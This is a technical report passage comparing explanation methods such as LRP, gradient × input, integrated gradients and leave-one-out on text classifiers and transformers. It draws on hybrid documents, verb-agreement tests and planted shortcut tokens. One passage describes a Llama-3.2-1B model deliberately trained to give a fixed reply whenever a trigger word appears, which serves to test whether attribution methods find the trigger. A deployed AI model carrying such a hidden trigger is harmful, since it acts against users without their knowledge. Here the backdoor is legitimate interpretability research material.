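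Conservation still does not determine how to divide relevance between the two factors of a gated layer. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, give one factor the share λ and the other 1 − λ, and prove that every λ between 0 and 1 conserves the score. They choose one half because it matches the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In a simple product, whichever factor is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes everything, so each receives half on average. Because an attribution can reproduce the score without being faithful, they also replaced the audio with silence or the video with black frames. The resulting changes in the score largely agreed with their attributions.

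## Texts with planted answers

If researchers know in advance which words a classifier must use, they can check an explanation directly. The arithmetic task had known answers only for sequences of numbers, but other studies create them in text. Some assemble a document so that the evidence for a class should lie in one part of it, and others add a word to the training data that reveals the label. An added word provides a controlled standard for what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey note that human annotations alone cannot provide one.

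The two designs favour different methods. LRP does well on assembled documents. Gradient length, which ranks words exactly as SA does, lost most of the earlier comparisons, but it is the best method for finding added words when the classifier is BERT, a transformer.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of test documents and joined them in groups of ten. They did this with posts from 20 Newsgroups and with positive and negative Yelp reviews. A network classified each hybrid document, and each method explained the predicted class. If the network predicts sci.space, the evidence should be in a sentence from a sci.space post, so a method scores a hit when its highest-ranked word comes from such a sentence. The team discarded hybrids whose predicted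 class matched none of the ten sentences, which removed 14–20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp hybrids.

They tested a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, a simpler gated network (GRU), and two quasi-recurrent networks (QGRU and QLSTM), which combine convolution with gates. For LRP, they used the ε-rule and gave the gates no relevance, as in the source-takes-all rule. They also included two methods that this report has not yet described.

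- DeepLIFT works backward like LRP, but it redistributes the difference between the class score of the document and that of a baseline input, here one with all embeddings set to zero.
- LIMSSE, the team's own variant of LIME, runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of one to six consecutive words. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the words in the snippet.

The table gives the percentage of hits. The first five columns of results are for newsgroups and the last two for Yelp.

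| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 45 | 47 | 25 | 33 | 79 | 67 | 68 |
| Gradient × input | 79 | 76 | 59 | 72 | 89 | 81 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 81 | 68 | 60 | 68 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Leave-one-out | 78 | 75 | 54 | 76 | 82 | 85 | 61 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 79 | 77 | 77 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 70 |
| LRP | 82 | 83 | 79 | 85 | 89 | 91 | 86 |
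| DeepLIFT | 82 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 89 | 94 | 87 |
| LIMSSE | 85 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 89 | 93 | 91 |
| *Random word* | *20* | *19* | *22* | *22* | *21* | *70* | *66* |

LRP and gradient × input tie on both CNNs, as expected, because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. On the newsgroup LSTM, LRP scores 20 points higher than gradient × input. This result further supports the way LRP handles gates, and it comes from a test that deletes no words.

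On Yelp, choosing a word by gradient length was never more than two percentage points better than choosing one at random, and with two of the five networks it was worse. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the method does poorly because it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and a hybrid review usually contains both.

Leave-one-out again works poorly when several words can substitute for one another. Deleting seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one raised the hit rate for the newsgroup LSTM from 54% to 77%.

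The choice of output also matters when there are only two classes. On the Yelp CNN, gradient × input rose from 86% to 95% when the team explained the class's probability instead of its score. As with occlusion on the film reviews, only the probability also depends on the rival class. LRP starts from the score, which the team suspects is why LRP had modest results on some Yelp networks.

The known answer is only approximate. A positive review may contain a complaint, so a method can pick the right word in a sentence that counts as wrong. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute percentages too literally, but consider comparisons between methods valid. The test also scores only the top word, so a method that found one good word and ranked all the others at random would get a perfect score.

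### Finding the subject of a verb

Topic and sentiment often depend on short phrases, so to test explanations of longer dependencies, Poerner and colleagues trained networks to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", although "editor" is closer. A method scores a hit when it ranks the subject highest. The percentages below cover about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences whose verb form the networks predicted correctly.

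| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 48 | 23 | 63 | 19 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 62 | 73 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 90 | 87 | 78 | 84 |
| Leave-one-out, word cut | 81 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| Leave-one-out, word blanked | 91 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Blanking seven words at a time | 64 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| LRP | 90 | 90 | 86 | 91 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 90 | 85 | 91 |
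| LIMSSE | 62 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
| *Always the last word before the verb* | *66* | *67* | *66* | *67* |

LIMSSE, the best method on most of the hybrid documents, does worse on this task than always picking the last word in three of the four networks. Its snippets contain at most six words, so they cannot reveal longer dependencies. Perturbing seven words at a time hurts on this task, although it helped on the newsgroup LSTM. Replacing a single word with a blank works better than deleting it, probably because it disturbs the sentence structure less. Only LRP and DeepLIFT are close to the top in both tasks.

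The team also examined about 20,000 wrong predictions, where another noun with the predicted grammatical number may have misled the network. LRP gave its highest relevance to such a noun in 52–63% of cases, compared with 34–46% for gradient × input. The known answer has exceptions here too. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural, but it does not count as a hit because it is not a noun.

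Later studies applied the agreement test to transformers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) reports that gradient length, gradient × input and erasure matched the linguistic evidence less well than ALTI-Logit, a method that divides the output score among the words by following the attention layers. ALTI-Logit's advantage was especially clear when the subject was far from the verb. In 2025, Arras and colleagues built an agreement benchmark from natural sentences for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. They explain the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, so the explanation also accounts for the rival class. Their measures include the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject, which takes into account more of the explanation than its top word.

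### Planted shortcuts

Hybrid documents and agreement sentences do not guarantee that the network uses the expected words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted a cue and then checked that the model relied on it. They had in mind a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as associating a particular name with one label. In one example from a BERT sentiment classifier, gradient length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. The developer could not tell from these explanations whether the suspicion was right.

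The team used two sets of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if a second, context token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

They copied some of the original texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match the shortcut. These texts enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone was informative about the label.

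On a test set in which every text contains the shortcut, the networks trained with it reached at least 99.7% accuracy, which shows that they learned the shortcut. Networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same set, so nothing else in those texts predicts the label. The networks trained with the shortcut could still do the original task, as their accuracy on the unmodified test sets fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

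Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning first for a single-token shortcut and in the top two for the others. The results below are percentages for SST2.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
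| Mean of the gradient | 28 | 23 | 28 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 100 | 77 | 85 | 79 | 27 | 14 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

Gradient × input finds the single token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. Gradient length is almost perfect in BERT, with a precision of at least 87% on every dataset. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. They did not test LRP, which is closely related to gradient × input in ReLU networks but not in BERT.

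The results also vary within one architecture. In the LSTM, gradient length found the single token in 100% of the IMDB texts but only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Gradient × input also found the single token in every IMDB text, but its precision there fell to 35% when the shortcut required a context token.

Small choices can change the ranking of methods. Taking the mean of a word's slopes instead of the length of the slope vector lowers precision in BERT from 99% to 41%. Another team found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's use of the mean.

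The baseline of integrated gradients matters just as much. For the ordered pair in BERT, precision was 14% with a padding token and 71% with a mask token. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME did better with 1,000 altered texts than with 100. For BERT's context shortcut, replacing words with the unknown-word token gave 88%, and the mask token gave 62%. The team suspects this is because training on the reviews adjusted the embedding of the unknown-word token but not that of the mask token.

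Gradient length does not perform best in every planted test on BERT. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a male, a female and a non-binary version and trained classifiers to tell them apart. A correct explanation should highlight the altered words, such as "she" and "her". Integrated gradients did best on BERT, while gradient × input did best on a small attention network trained from scratch.

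The choice of measure may partly explain the difference. GECOBench uses the share of total relevance that falls on the altered words. If one planted word in a 30-word sentence gets 10% of the relevance and the others get about 3% each, the planted word ranks first and precision is 100%, but its share is only 10%. Wilming and colleagues chose a measure that does not penalize a method for highlighting only "she", since the model may not use "her". The two-token shortcuts avoid this ambiguity because the model needs both tokens.

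Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, assigned random labels to beer reviews so that the original text could not predict them. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which required using the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

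In another version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label. Those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs, although every network was over 97% accurate. Bastings and colleagues report results from a single run, so some of the differences in their table might not recur with newly trained networks.

### Unit tests

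Programmers use unit tests to check one small function at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanation methods in *XAI-Units*. Most of their tests pair a synthetic dataset with a small network whose weights they set by hand, so that each network has one known behaviour.

One network has features that cancel others, much as a negation can cancel a word of praise. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 10c), with x = 3 and c = 1. The result is 0 because c suppresses x. The neuron is inactive, so its slope is zero and gradient × input gives both inputs a relevance of 0. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders of adding them. If x is added first, it contributes 3 and c then contributes −3. If c is added first, both contribute 0. The averages are 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c, which show that the two inputs have opposing effects.

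In the benchmark's hand-built version, Shapley sampling had a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In networks trained on the same task, integrated gradients (0.060) and DeepLIFT (0.061) had slightly lower errors than Shapley sampling (0.068). Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, so a single inactive neuron hides less of it. The hand-built network therefore shows a real weakness but overstates how much it matters in trained networks.

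One version of the language model Llama-3.2-1B was trained to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The scores below measure how much of the relevance falls on the trigger, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.08 | 1.00 |
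| Shapley sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. The methods rank in the same order in both versions, but the scores in the first are too low to support much of a conclusion. Even leave-one-out scored close to zero in that version, so the reply may have depended on more than the trigger. In the second version, removing the trigger removes the reason for the fixed reply, which favours leave-one-out. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of integrated gradients to its straight path between two embeddings, because the points in between don't correspond to any word.

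*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also reports poor results for gradient methods on language models. On a curated dataset with distracting words, gradient- and attention-based methods had negative alignment scores, while HETA scored at least 4.2 with every model.

### From one strong cue to many weak ones

A planted cue is much easier to find than the evidence in most real texts. Suppose a planted word contributes 5 to the class score, every other word contributes less than 0.3, and a method's estimates are off by up to 1. The method will still always rank the planted word first. If the planted word is absent and the decision depends on twenty words with contributions between −0.3 and 0.3, the same errors could put them in almost any order.

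The results for gradient length confirm that a method can succeed on one of these tests and fail on another. Bastings et al. and Poerner et al. both tested it on bidirectional LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. It found the single planted token in at least 95% of Bastings et al.'s film reviews, but scored 67% on Poerner et al.'s Yelp hybrids, below the 70% for random words. The two tests differ in their datasets and trained networks, but also in how much competing evidence the text contains. A planted token decides the label on its own, so a method can find it without distinguishing evidence for the class from evidence against it. In a hybrid review, a method that ignores this distinction can easily choose a word from a passage of the opposite class.

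In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used weaker cues. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only with positive labels and another's only with negative ones. When the names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "negative" name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, so the model often still followed the rest of the text. When they occurred in 1%, the model misclassified every review with a conflicting name.

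The team then tested whether explanation methods gave the planted name a larger score than a random name in the same review. LIME and the team's own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to words, separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. The team's method had an advantage because the team designed it after studying how these same models process the names. A weak cue also makes the known answer less certain, because a low score may be correct in a review where the name had little influence.

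One of Hao's hand-built LSTMs decides whether a string has more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to its memory for every "a" and subtracting the same amount for every "b". Each letter counts equally, so all letters should receive relevances of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b". Gradient × input and integrated gradients produced this pattern, but LRP did not.

LRP can assign zero relevance to letters whose effects cancel out. In the string "aba", each "a" adds 1 to the network's memory and the "b" subtracts 1, so the memory goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Working backward, LRP divides the final 1 between the previous memory, which was 0, and the last letter, which added 1, so the last letter gets all the relevance and the first two get none. Hao tested 1,000 strings that each began with a balanced stretch like this. In the network whose gates were closest to fully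 open, LRP gave these stretches zero relevance in 99.8% of the strings. If a sentiment network worked this way, LRP could ignore an opening whose positive and negative words cancel out and assign relevance only to the opinion at the end. A test that checks only the most relevant word would miss the problem, because the last "a" is a valid answer.

When evidence comes from several sources, there may be no single correct answer to plant. Zhou and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. They kept each original label with probability r and reversed it otherwise, then altered the image to match the new label, for example by adding a watermark. At r = 0.5, only the alteration predicts the label, so it should receive all the relevance. At higher values, the bird also helps predict the label. For a perfect classifier, Shapley values then imply only that the alteration's share should be at least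 1.5 − r, so at r = 0.8 any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. Many of the methods still gave shares outside the permitted range.

### Failing an easy test

Researchers who use planted cues accept that the cues are simple. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its synthetic settings may look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that only synthetic models guarantee a known behaviour. Zhou and colleagues describe their criteria as necessary conditions. A method that finds a planted cue may still fail on a real text, but there is no reason to trust a method with subtler evidence if it misses a cue the model certainly uses.

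This argument is sound if the model really uses the cue and the method is meant to measure that use. For example, leave-one-out may give low scores to two interchangeable cues because the model can still use one when the other is deleted. Those scores are correct for single deletions but unhelpful to someone looking for shortcuts.

A failure is also evidence only against the version tested, on similar models. Gradient × input scored 29% on BERT but 100% on an LSTM, so the BERT result is no reason to avoid using it on an LSTM. Some failures come from the software. DeepLIFT failed a simple XAI-Units test with an average error of 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to a normalization step that Captum, a popular software library, applied to the wrong output. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

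Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on the real classifier. Developers train a similar classifier that must use a known feature, then check whether the method finds that feature. For text, the results of Bastings and colleagues suggest planting a cue that depends on two words together, since several methods that found every single-token cue missed many of the pairs.

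## Transformer classifiers and the comparison with leave-one-out

Gradient × input was much better at finding planted tokens in an LSTM than in BERT, probably in part because it no longer divides up the class score in two components of the transformer, attention and layer normalization. LRP needs its own rules for both. The main LRP variants for transformers use the same rule for normalization but different rules for attention. Which attention rule looks better depends partly on whether researchers use leave-one-out as the standard.

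### Attention and normalization

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In an attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its vector. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query by the keys of all the tokens, which gives a matching score qᵢ for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values xᵢ:

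y = Σᵢ pᵢ · xᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ).

The text therefore affects the output in two ways, through the values and through the weights.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a similar scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + ε).

This ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is unrelated to the stabilizer in LRP's ε-rule.

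### Where gradient × input loses the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how the total relevance under gradient × input changes in each component. In normalization, the total before the layer is the total after it multiplied by

1 − Var / (ε + Var).

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance is left, because the sum of gradient × input measures how the score changes when all the inputs grow by the same proportion, and normalization cancels that growth.

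For example, normalization turns the vector (3, 2, 1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the class score is the first output, 1.22, gradient × input gives the three inputs scores of 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20, which add up to zero apart from rounding. If we treat the standard deviation as a constant, the scores are 2.45, −0.82 and −0.41, which add up to the class score of 1.22.

BERT adds a token's word, position and segment embeddings and immediately normalizes the sum. The gradient × input score of the summed embedding, taken before the normalization layer, is therefore practically zero for every token. If a researcher multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone, the result is the negative of the combined score for the position and segment embeddings. Both results follow from the formula, and they may help explain why gradient × input missed so many planted tokens.

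Attention usually changes the total too. Ali and colleagues show that the total before an attention head exceeds the total after it by

2 · Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ,

where the sum runs over the head's outputs and Covⱼ is the covariance between matching scores and values, with each token counted according to its attention weight. (They assume centred inputs, but the derivation works without that assumption.) Matching scores and values come from the same vectors, so the covariance is rarely zero.

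Suppose an attention head averages two words whose values are 1 and −1, each word's key equals its value, and the query is 1. The matching scores are then 1 and −1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76, which we take as the class score.

| Method | First word (1) | Second word (−1) | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| LRP, weights held constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |

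The relevances from gradient × input add up to more than twice the score. The method also gives the second word a small positive relevance, although that word lowers the average.

### Holding the weights and the scale constant

Ali and colleagues restore the total relevance by treating the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalization as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the values, as under the source-takes-all rule. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

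To apply the rules, programmers only need to mark the weights and scaling factors so that the software computes no gradients for them, then run gradient × input as usual. On SST-2, this took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input. The relevances added up to nearly the class score, and Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases in the linear layers.

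They tested the method in two ways. In the first, they started from a text containing only unknown-word tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the second, they replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with those of smallest absolute relevance, and measured how far the model's output moved from its original value.

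| Method | IMDB, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | IMDB, removing (lower is better) | SST-2, removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.872 | 0.821 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
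| Normalization rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and uses nothing else from the network. Combining both rules worked best on these two datasets and on the study's other seven, five of which also contain text.

Most of the improvement comes from the normalization rule. On SST-2, the normalization rule alone raises the restoring score by 0.060 over gradient × input, and both rules together raise it by 0.061. On IMDB, the attention rule alone does slightly worse than gradient × input. The 2022 results are therefore much stronger evidence for holding the scale constant than for holding the attention weights constant.

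The classifiers were also fairly weak. They used embeddings from BERT and reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, while the fine-tuned BERT models in a 2025 study reached 92.4% and 93.0%. This early implementation of LRP was also incomplete, because, as Arras and colleagues noted in 2025, it didn't apply LRP to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, which sit between the attention layers. It used the functions' ordinary slopes, whereas full LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged.

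Ali and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to see how names affect its sentiment predictions. They explained the difference between its positive and negative scores, so the relevances took both classes into account. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed sentences most strongly towards a positive label, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" towards a negative one. They found no consistent difference between male and female names.

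### Sending relevance through the weights

CP-LRP gives no relevance to queries and keys, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no relevance in that head. Similarly, a word that closes a forget gate gets none under source-takes-all. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the attention weights too. It uses the same normalization rule as CP-LRP and adds two rules for attention.

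The first is the half rule, applied to each attention weight and the value it multiplies. The matching score is itself a product of query and key, and the rule divides its relevance in the same way. The second rule takes relevance back through the softmax, from the weights to the matching scores:

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ)).

This rule approximates the softmax linearly at the actual matching scores and leaves some relevance in a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues consider that appropriate because the softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, much as a layer with a bias produces an output when its input is zero. They report that earlier LRP variants, which forced the softmax to conserve relevance, could become numerically unstable.

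In the two-word head, AttnLRP assigns a relevance of 0.49 to the first word, −0.01 to the second and 0.10 to the query. These add up to 0.59, and the constant term absorbs the remaining 0.17. The second word's relevance is now close to zero because the negative relevance of its value nearly cancels the positive relevance of its key.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it classified IMDB reviews. As in the Mamba study, they measured the area between the curves for the two removal orders. AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72, ahead of integrated gradients at 1.23 and gradient × input at 0.12. Random scores gave −0.01. The reported error margins are 0.05 or less, much smaller than AttnLRP's lead.

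But the comparison doesn't isolate the attention rule. In a question-answering test, AttnLRP's top token was in the correct answer 94% of the time for Flan-T5-XL, compared with 91% for CP-LRP. For Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. Achtibat and colleagues link the larger gap to Mixtral's extra components, including feed-forward layers that multiply two signals. LLaMa 2 also has these gated layers, so some of AttnLRP's lead on IMDB may come from how it handles them rather than from its attention rule.

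### The same function, bracketed differently

An explanation method has implementation invariance if it gives identical relevances for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Leave-one-out has this property because it uses only the network's outputs, and integrated gradients has it because it depends only on the function's slopes. LRP uses intermediate values, so its results can depend on how a program arranges the calculation. Earlier studies found such violations of implementation invariance for ReLUs and for batch normalization, another kind of rescaling layer.

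*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's equal division also violates the property. The paper's example is y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where y = 24.

| Calculation | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal division, x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

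In the first calculation, the outer product gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the bracket, which then divides its share between x₁ and x₂. Moving the bracket gives x₁ the larger share instead, even though the function and its slopes stay the same.

Achtibat and colleagues' general rule for N factors would give 8 to each input if applied to the triple product as a single operation, so the problem comes from applying the rule to two factors at a time. Source-takes-all would avoid it in this example: if x₃ is the source, it gets all 24 with either bracketing. But someone has to choose the source, and the function gives no reason to prefer x₃ to the other two.

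To check whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, so that the product of queries, keys and values could be bracketed either way. They trained two networks, one with each bracketing, to recognize handwritten digits. The networks shared weights and so computed the same function. The AttnLRP relevances for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

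Integrated gradients gave identical relevances for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so an invariant method can still disagree with leave-one-out. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so they can't be regrouped. The experiment confirms the flaw in the rule but doesn't measure how much the flaw distorts explanations of BERT.

### Correlation with leave-one-out

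You and colleagues then compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on two public BERT classifiers of film reviews, one for SST and one for IMDB. For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from the attention layers and recorded how much the predicted class's score changed. For each text, they correlated these changes with each method's relevances, then averaged the correlations over the dataset. They also removed tokens starting with the most relevant, repeated this starting with the least relevant, and subtracted the first result from the second. A higher difference is better.

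| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP is much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP is, but on IMDB the two are practically tied. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on removal tests, but their results support this only for SST, where AttnLRP's lead is small, and CP-LRP does better on IMDB.

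Even 0.52 is a modest correlation, since a straight-line fit to CP-LRP's relevances would account for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the variation in leave-one-out within a typical SST sentence. The correlations may also depend on how You and colleagues rescale each set of scores to add up to 1. If they divide by the plain sum, a set with a negative total changes sign, and so does its correlation.

They attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax rule and suggest two sources of error. One is that equal matching scores produce equal weights, so LRP would spread relevance evenly over tokens that contribute nothing. But when the matching scores are zero, AttnLRP's rule returns zero, because it multiplies by the matching score. The other is that a linear approximation describes only small changes, while removing a token can change the attention weights greatly. This second explanation is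 more convincing, and it applies to any method that relies on slopes at a single point.

### Which layers matter

CP-LRP and AttnLRP can be combined by using one method's attention rule in some layers and the other's in the rest. You et al. started from AttnLRP and switched BERT's twelve layers to the CP-LRP rule individually, cumulatively from the first layer, and cumulatively from the last. The table shows some of the combinations.

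| Layers with the CP-LRP rule | SST, correlation | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 9–12 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
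| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the middle and later layers account for most of the gain. Changing only layers 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than changing all twelve. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in these layers, where they also find flatter attention weights.

The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well. The highest correlation with leave-one-out, 0.30, comes from changing the first seven, eight or nine layers. Changing only the last two lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but improves the removal score from 6.36 to 6.67.

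The SST removal scores also vary too much to rank the two methods. CP-LRP scores 0.79 with its rule in every layer and 0.98 when the first layer keeps AttnLRP's rule. This difference is almost five times the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and the study gives no error margins for either.

### Leave-one-out as the reference

You et al. chose leave-one-out as the reference because it is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the implementation. It requires a lot of computation in large models, so a method that closely approximated it with less computation would be useful.

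However, leave-one-out does poorly on their removal tests. On IMDB it scores 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP variant. One likely reason is that a long review often repeats the same judgement in different words, so one word can make up for the loss of another. Correlated features in IMDB's longer texts may also explain why CP-LRP gains so little there, as You and colleagues suggest. The test also removes IMDB tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out measures them one at a time, so its scores miss any joint effect within a block.

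If deleting a single word barely changes the score of a long review, a correlation of 0.25 between LRP and leave-one-out is hard to interpret. LRP may have highlighted the wrong words, or leave-one-out may have failed to detect words that matter.

Removing a token can also create an input unlike anything in training. Hidden positions in BERT's input are normally only padding at the end of a text, whereas this test hides one in the middle of a sentence. You et al. acknowledge that this change may affect the model in ways unrelated to the missing word.

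Both objections are weaker for the RoBERTa experiment by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, who trained the model on masked text and recalculated the scores. These conditions make leave-one-out a better reference than it is for an off-the-shelf BERT classifier.

The purpose of the explanation also matters, because the effect of deleting a word can differ from its share of the score. In the triple product, the three deletion effects add up to 72, but the score is only 24. In the two-word attention head, removing the first word lowers the output by 1.76 and removing the second raises it by 0.24. These changes are exactly twice CP-LRP's relevances, but only because the two values are opposites. A high correlation between LRP and leave-one-out would show that LRP can replace leave-one-out with less computation, but a low correlation doesn't establish that LRP is unfaithful.

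### Relevance for word positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need information about positions. BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding, while LLaMA rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods discard the relevance of this positional information. In a model like BERT, the word embeddings alone then can't account for the whole score.

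Their method, PA-LRP, keeps AttnLRP's rules and adds a positional relevance for each token. For position embeddings, the ε-rule divides relevance between the word and its position. For rotations, each layer gives a token's position half the relevance of the token's rotated query and half that of its rotated key. The rule for rotations can't work with CP-LRP, which gives queries and keys no relevance.

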